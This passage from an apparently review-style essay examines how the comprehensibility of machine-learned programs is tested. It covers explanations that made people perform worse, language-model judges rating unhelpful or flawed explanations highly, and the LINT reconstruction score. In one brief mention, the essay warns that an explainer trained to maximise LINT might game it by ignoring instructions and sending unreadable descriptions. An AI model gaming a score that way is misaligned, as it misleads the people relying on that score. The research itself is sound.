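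The improvement is large, but the first score may understate what the students could do. Five of the seven questions asked whether the relation held between two things, so guessing would produce an average of 2.5 correct answers on those five. Many students probably left questions unanswered or said they didn't know. Even so, the average score after reading the program was far higher than guessing would explain.

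Without such a test, researchers could have called the program comprehensible just because it consisted of rules, as many of the papers on temporal logic did. But relying on the test alone could also lead to a wrong decision. In an earlier experiment, Muggleton and colleagues asked 78 students to give each of four family-relation programs a meaningful name and answer seven questions about it.

| Program | Students who named it correctly | Average score with the right name | Average score with a wrong name |
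|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

Students who recognised the relation scored higher, but 46 students who gave the grandfather program a wrong name still answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly. If a system discovered a new scientific rule, a researcher who saw only scores like these might assume that readers knew what the rule meant, when many could only apply it.

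Program length would also have been a misleading substitute for a test. Adding a rule for "parent" cut the great-grandparent program from eight rules to three, but scores improved only with marginal significance (p = 0.09), and only when the program used meaningless names and students answered the questions before trying to name it.

### A correct explanation that made people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) looked for cases in which a learned program makes people perform worse. They define the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who received it minus the accuracy of people who learned from examples alone. A negative result means the explanation was harmful.

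Their participants played the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. There are three islands with three territories each, and a player wins by taking a whole island or three territories with the same resource. A system learned a winning strategy as a logic program, and the researchers translated its rules into text and pictures:

- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two moves, create two threats while leaving the opponent with none.
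- To win in three moves, create one threat, so that the opponent has to block it, and then create two.

The researchers recruited 90 people online and analysed the 58 whose initial scores were close to average. Half received explanations during training, and the other half saw only which moves were right. Explanations helped people find wins in two moves (p = 0.028) but made no clear difference for wins in one move. For wins in three moves, people performed worse after receiving the explanations (p = 0.005).

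Someone who judged the strategy by whether it was correct and written as rules would have taught all three parts, including the harmful one. Looking only at the total score could have hidden both effects, because the gain on one type of question would offset the loss on another. The final survey asked participants for their gender, age and education, so the experiment can't show whether they noticed that the harmful explanations made them perform worse.

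Ai and colleagues explain the results with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation is inside the window if it is simple enough to learn and saves enough effort when people use it.

The limit on learning is based on the idea that people search through possible rules until they find one that fits. The number of possible programs grows quickly with length:

```
possible programs = m^n × p^((1 + j) × n)
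```

Here *n* is the number of rules in the program, *m* is the number of templates for building a rule, *p* is the number of basic concepts available, and *j* is the largest number of conditions in a rule. For the Island Game, *m* is 4, *p* is 2 and *j* is 2.

| Rules in the program | Possible programs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | about 1 million |
| 7 | about 34 billion |

Ai and colleagues estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the online group could handle about two rules and a small group of students about four. The strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules, well above both estimates. The researchers suggest that people learned only part of the strategy and that this partial knowledge misled them.

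The limit on use concerns the effort of following a rule in one's head. The researchers estimate this effort by adding up the symbols a person must process at each step. An explanation can't help if following it takes as much effort as solving the problem with only the basic rules of the game. This would explain why people gained nothing from the explanation for winning in one move, which amounts to looking for a winning move, as they would have done anyway. Following the rule for winning in two moves takes less effort than working from the basic rules, because counting threats is easier than imagining every reply.

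These results fit the cognitive window but don't test it independently, because Ai and colleagues estimated how many rules people could handle from descriptions written in the same experiment. The harmful explanation was also the longest, so people may have become tired or confused. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, which the researchers attribute partly to adults already knowing the game.

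Teaching order matters too. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people without programming experience to merge two sorted lists and to sort a list from scratch (*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*). Learning to merge first led to better comprehension than learning to sort first. A researcher who tested an explanation of sorting on people who hadn't yet learned to merge might reject it, although it would work well later in the course.

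### High ratings from language models

For the explanations in these trials, experts had to write templates for each new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this work. A system learned a logic program, language models described it in plain English, and three language models rated the descriptions for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. Two of those three models had also written descriptions, so they were partly rating their own work.

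The program expressed a strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. Each test divides the possible locations of the fault into two groups, and the best test divides them as evenly as possible. The researchers scored each choice by how much uncertainty it would remove. With eight possible locations, these are the scores for three ways of dividing them:

| Split | Score |
|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 1.00 |
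| 2 and 6 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.54 |

Of the 144 people whose results the researchers analysed, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations written by the language models, and 42 read short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for circuits and for two related problems: finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in a sorted list. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to any of the three tasks.

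The language models that acted as judges had been much more positive. They rated the automated system's descriptions above those that a language model wrote when given only the program, and above the templates that had been used to teach people the Island Game and sorting. A developer who relied only on these ratings would have replaced the handwritten explanations with automated ones, which the trial gives no reason to do.

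However, the judges didn't compare exactly the same texts as the trial. The templates they rated lower came from the earlier experiments. For circuits, the judges used the experts' short explanations as reference answers. The ratings also came from language models, so they don't measure whether participants liked the explanations or felt they understood them.

The trial also doesn't prove that the automated explanations were useless. With groups of 40 and 62, it could easily have missed an improvement of less than about half a standard deviation. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who did best on their first question, those given the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than those given automated explanations or none. The automated explanations were no better than none. But Ai and colleagues found this after dividing the participants into subgroups,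 so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

They suggest that the automated explanations were too long for the task. The expert advised comparing the two groups each test would create and picking the test whose smaller group is largest. The automated version used four named strategies and a five-step procedure to reach the same conclusion. The judges were not told to penalise this extra complexity and may have rewarded it as depth.

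The judges also missed errors. One description proposed counting the components before and after a test point, which doesn't work for circuits with branches. Three judges gave it scores of 8, 6 and 9, apparently out of ten. The researchers checked the highest-rated descriptions before the trial and rejected several for mistakes like this. If they had relied on the judges alone, they could have taught people a wrong method.

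All the models involved, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well over a year old. Newer models might write better explanations and catch more errors, but only another trial with people could show whether people learn more from their explanations.

### Rebuilding a program from its description

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, removed people from the evaluation entirely. Their score, called LINT, depends on whether a language model can describe a program well enough for another model to rebuild it:

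1. An explainer reads the program and describes it in ordinary language.
2. A verifier checks the description for programming jargon and asks for a new one if it finds any.
3. A reconstructor reads only the description and the rules of the programming language, and writes a new program.
4. The researchers compare what the two programs do.

The score for a set of *n* programs is the average similarity between each original and its reconstruction:

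```
LINT = (1/n) × Σ B(program, rebuild(explain(program)))
```

*B* measures how similarly two programs behave, usually on a scale from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). The explainer is also told not to go through the code line by line, because otherwise it could pass on a complete copy of a program that nobody could understand.

Bashir and colleagues tested the score on obfuscated programs, which are deliberately made harder to read. They began with ten small programming problems, such as calculating a square root. GPT-4 rebuilt every ordinary solution correctly and none of the obfuscated ones, which were winning entries from a contest for unreadable code.

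They then tested policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight. They obfuscated these policies by adding lines of code that had no effect on play. The table shows how often the rebuilt policy chose the same actions as the original, and how often its matches ended with the same result.

| Policies | Measure | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
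|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by software | Same action | 95% | 87% | 73% |
| Written by software | Same result | 84% | 71% | 49% |
| Written by people | Same action | 98% | 92% | 85% |
| Written by people | Same result | 95% | 84% | 80% |

The researchers correctly predicted that the scores would fall as they added useless code. But high scores can be misleading because many policies for this game behave alike. A policy chosen at random from the software-written set would match another's actions 73% of the time, the same rate as the reconstructions of the most obfuscated policies. A description that scores 0.73 may therefore have captured almost nothing specific to the policy.

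Bashir and colleagues point out that a language model may have more knowledge than the intended reader, such as a beginner at strategy games, so a program that is clear to the model may not be clear to the reader. The model may also do poorly with an unfamiliar programming language that the reader knows well. They advise against training a system to maximise LINT, because the explainer might learn to ignore its instructions and send unreadable descriptions. They also describe studies with people as the gold standard.

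A high LINT score doesn't show that people find a program clear, because nobody has asked them. It also doesn't show that they can predict what the program will do. For the driving program described at the beginning, an explainer could write that the car moves left when another car is near ahead and the left lane is free, slows down if that lane is occupied, and otherwise keeps its lane and speed. A reconstructor could rebuild the program exactly from this explanation, which would give a perfect score of 1. Yet the reader called the same program clear and then wrongly predicted that the car would return to the right lane, a mistake that a developer relying on LINT would have had no warning of.

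LINT is also more generous than a test of people because it counts only the best of the reconstructor's five attempts. If each attempt independently had a 30% chance of rebuilding a program correctly, at least one would succeed 83% of the time. A person predicting what a car will do next usually gets one attempt.

Obfuscation is also an easy test to pass. Passing it shows that LINT separates ordinary code from code filled with useless lines, but designers more often have to choose between two reasonable versions, such as the text and the tree in the self-driving car experiment. The score also depends on the model. A stronger model might rebuild the contest entries, which would give them high scores even though people would find them just as hard to read.

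### Language models as test-takers

Other researchers replace the person in a prediction test with a language model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs using explanations, trains a second predictor without them, and measures the explanations' value by the difference in accuracy. The paper uses this difference to approximate how useful the explanations are to people, citing earlier evidence that simulatability correlates positively with people's evaluations of usefulness. But the driving-policy experiment and the research by Hase and Bansal give reason to doubt that this correlation holds for every kind of explanation.

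*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) raises a more basic problem in its subtitle: language models can "bypass explanations". A model might predict another model's answer correctly because it would have given the same answer itself. Subtracting the predictor's accuracy without explanations removes some of this advantage, but it can also make a good explanation look useless if the predictor could already predict most of the answers and a person could not.

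Automated prediction tests can reveal weaknesses in explanations that style ratings would miss. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, GPT-5-mini used explanations to predict how other models would answer altered questions. Rewriting the explanations more fluently did not necessarily improve its predictions, which seemed to depend more on the information the explanations contained. Someone who chose the explanations that read best could therefore have chosen ones that were no more informative than the others.

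The same may not hold for people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has both people and language models predict a model's behavior before and after seeing explanations, so researchers can check whether an explanation that helps a language model also helps a person.
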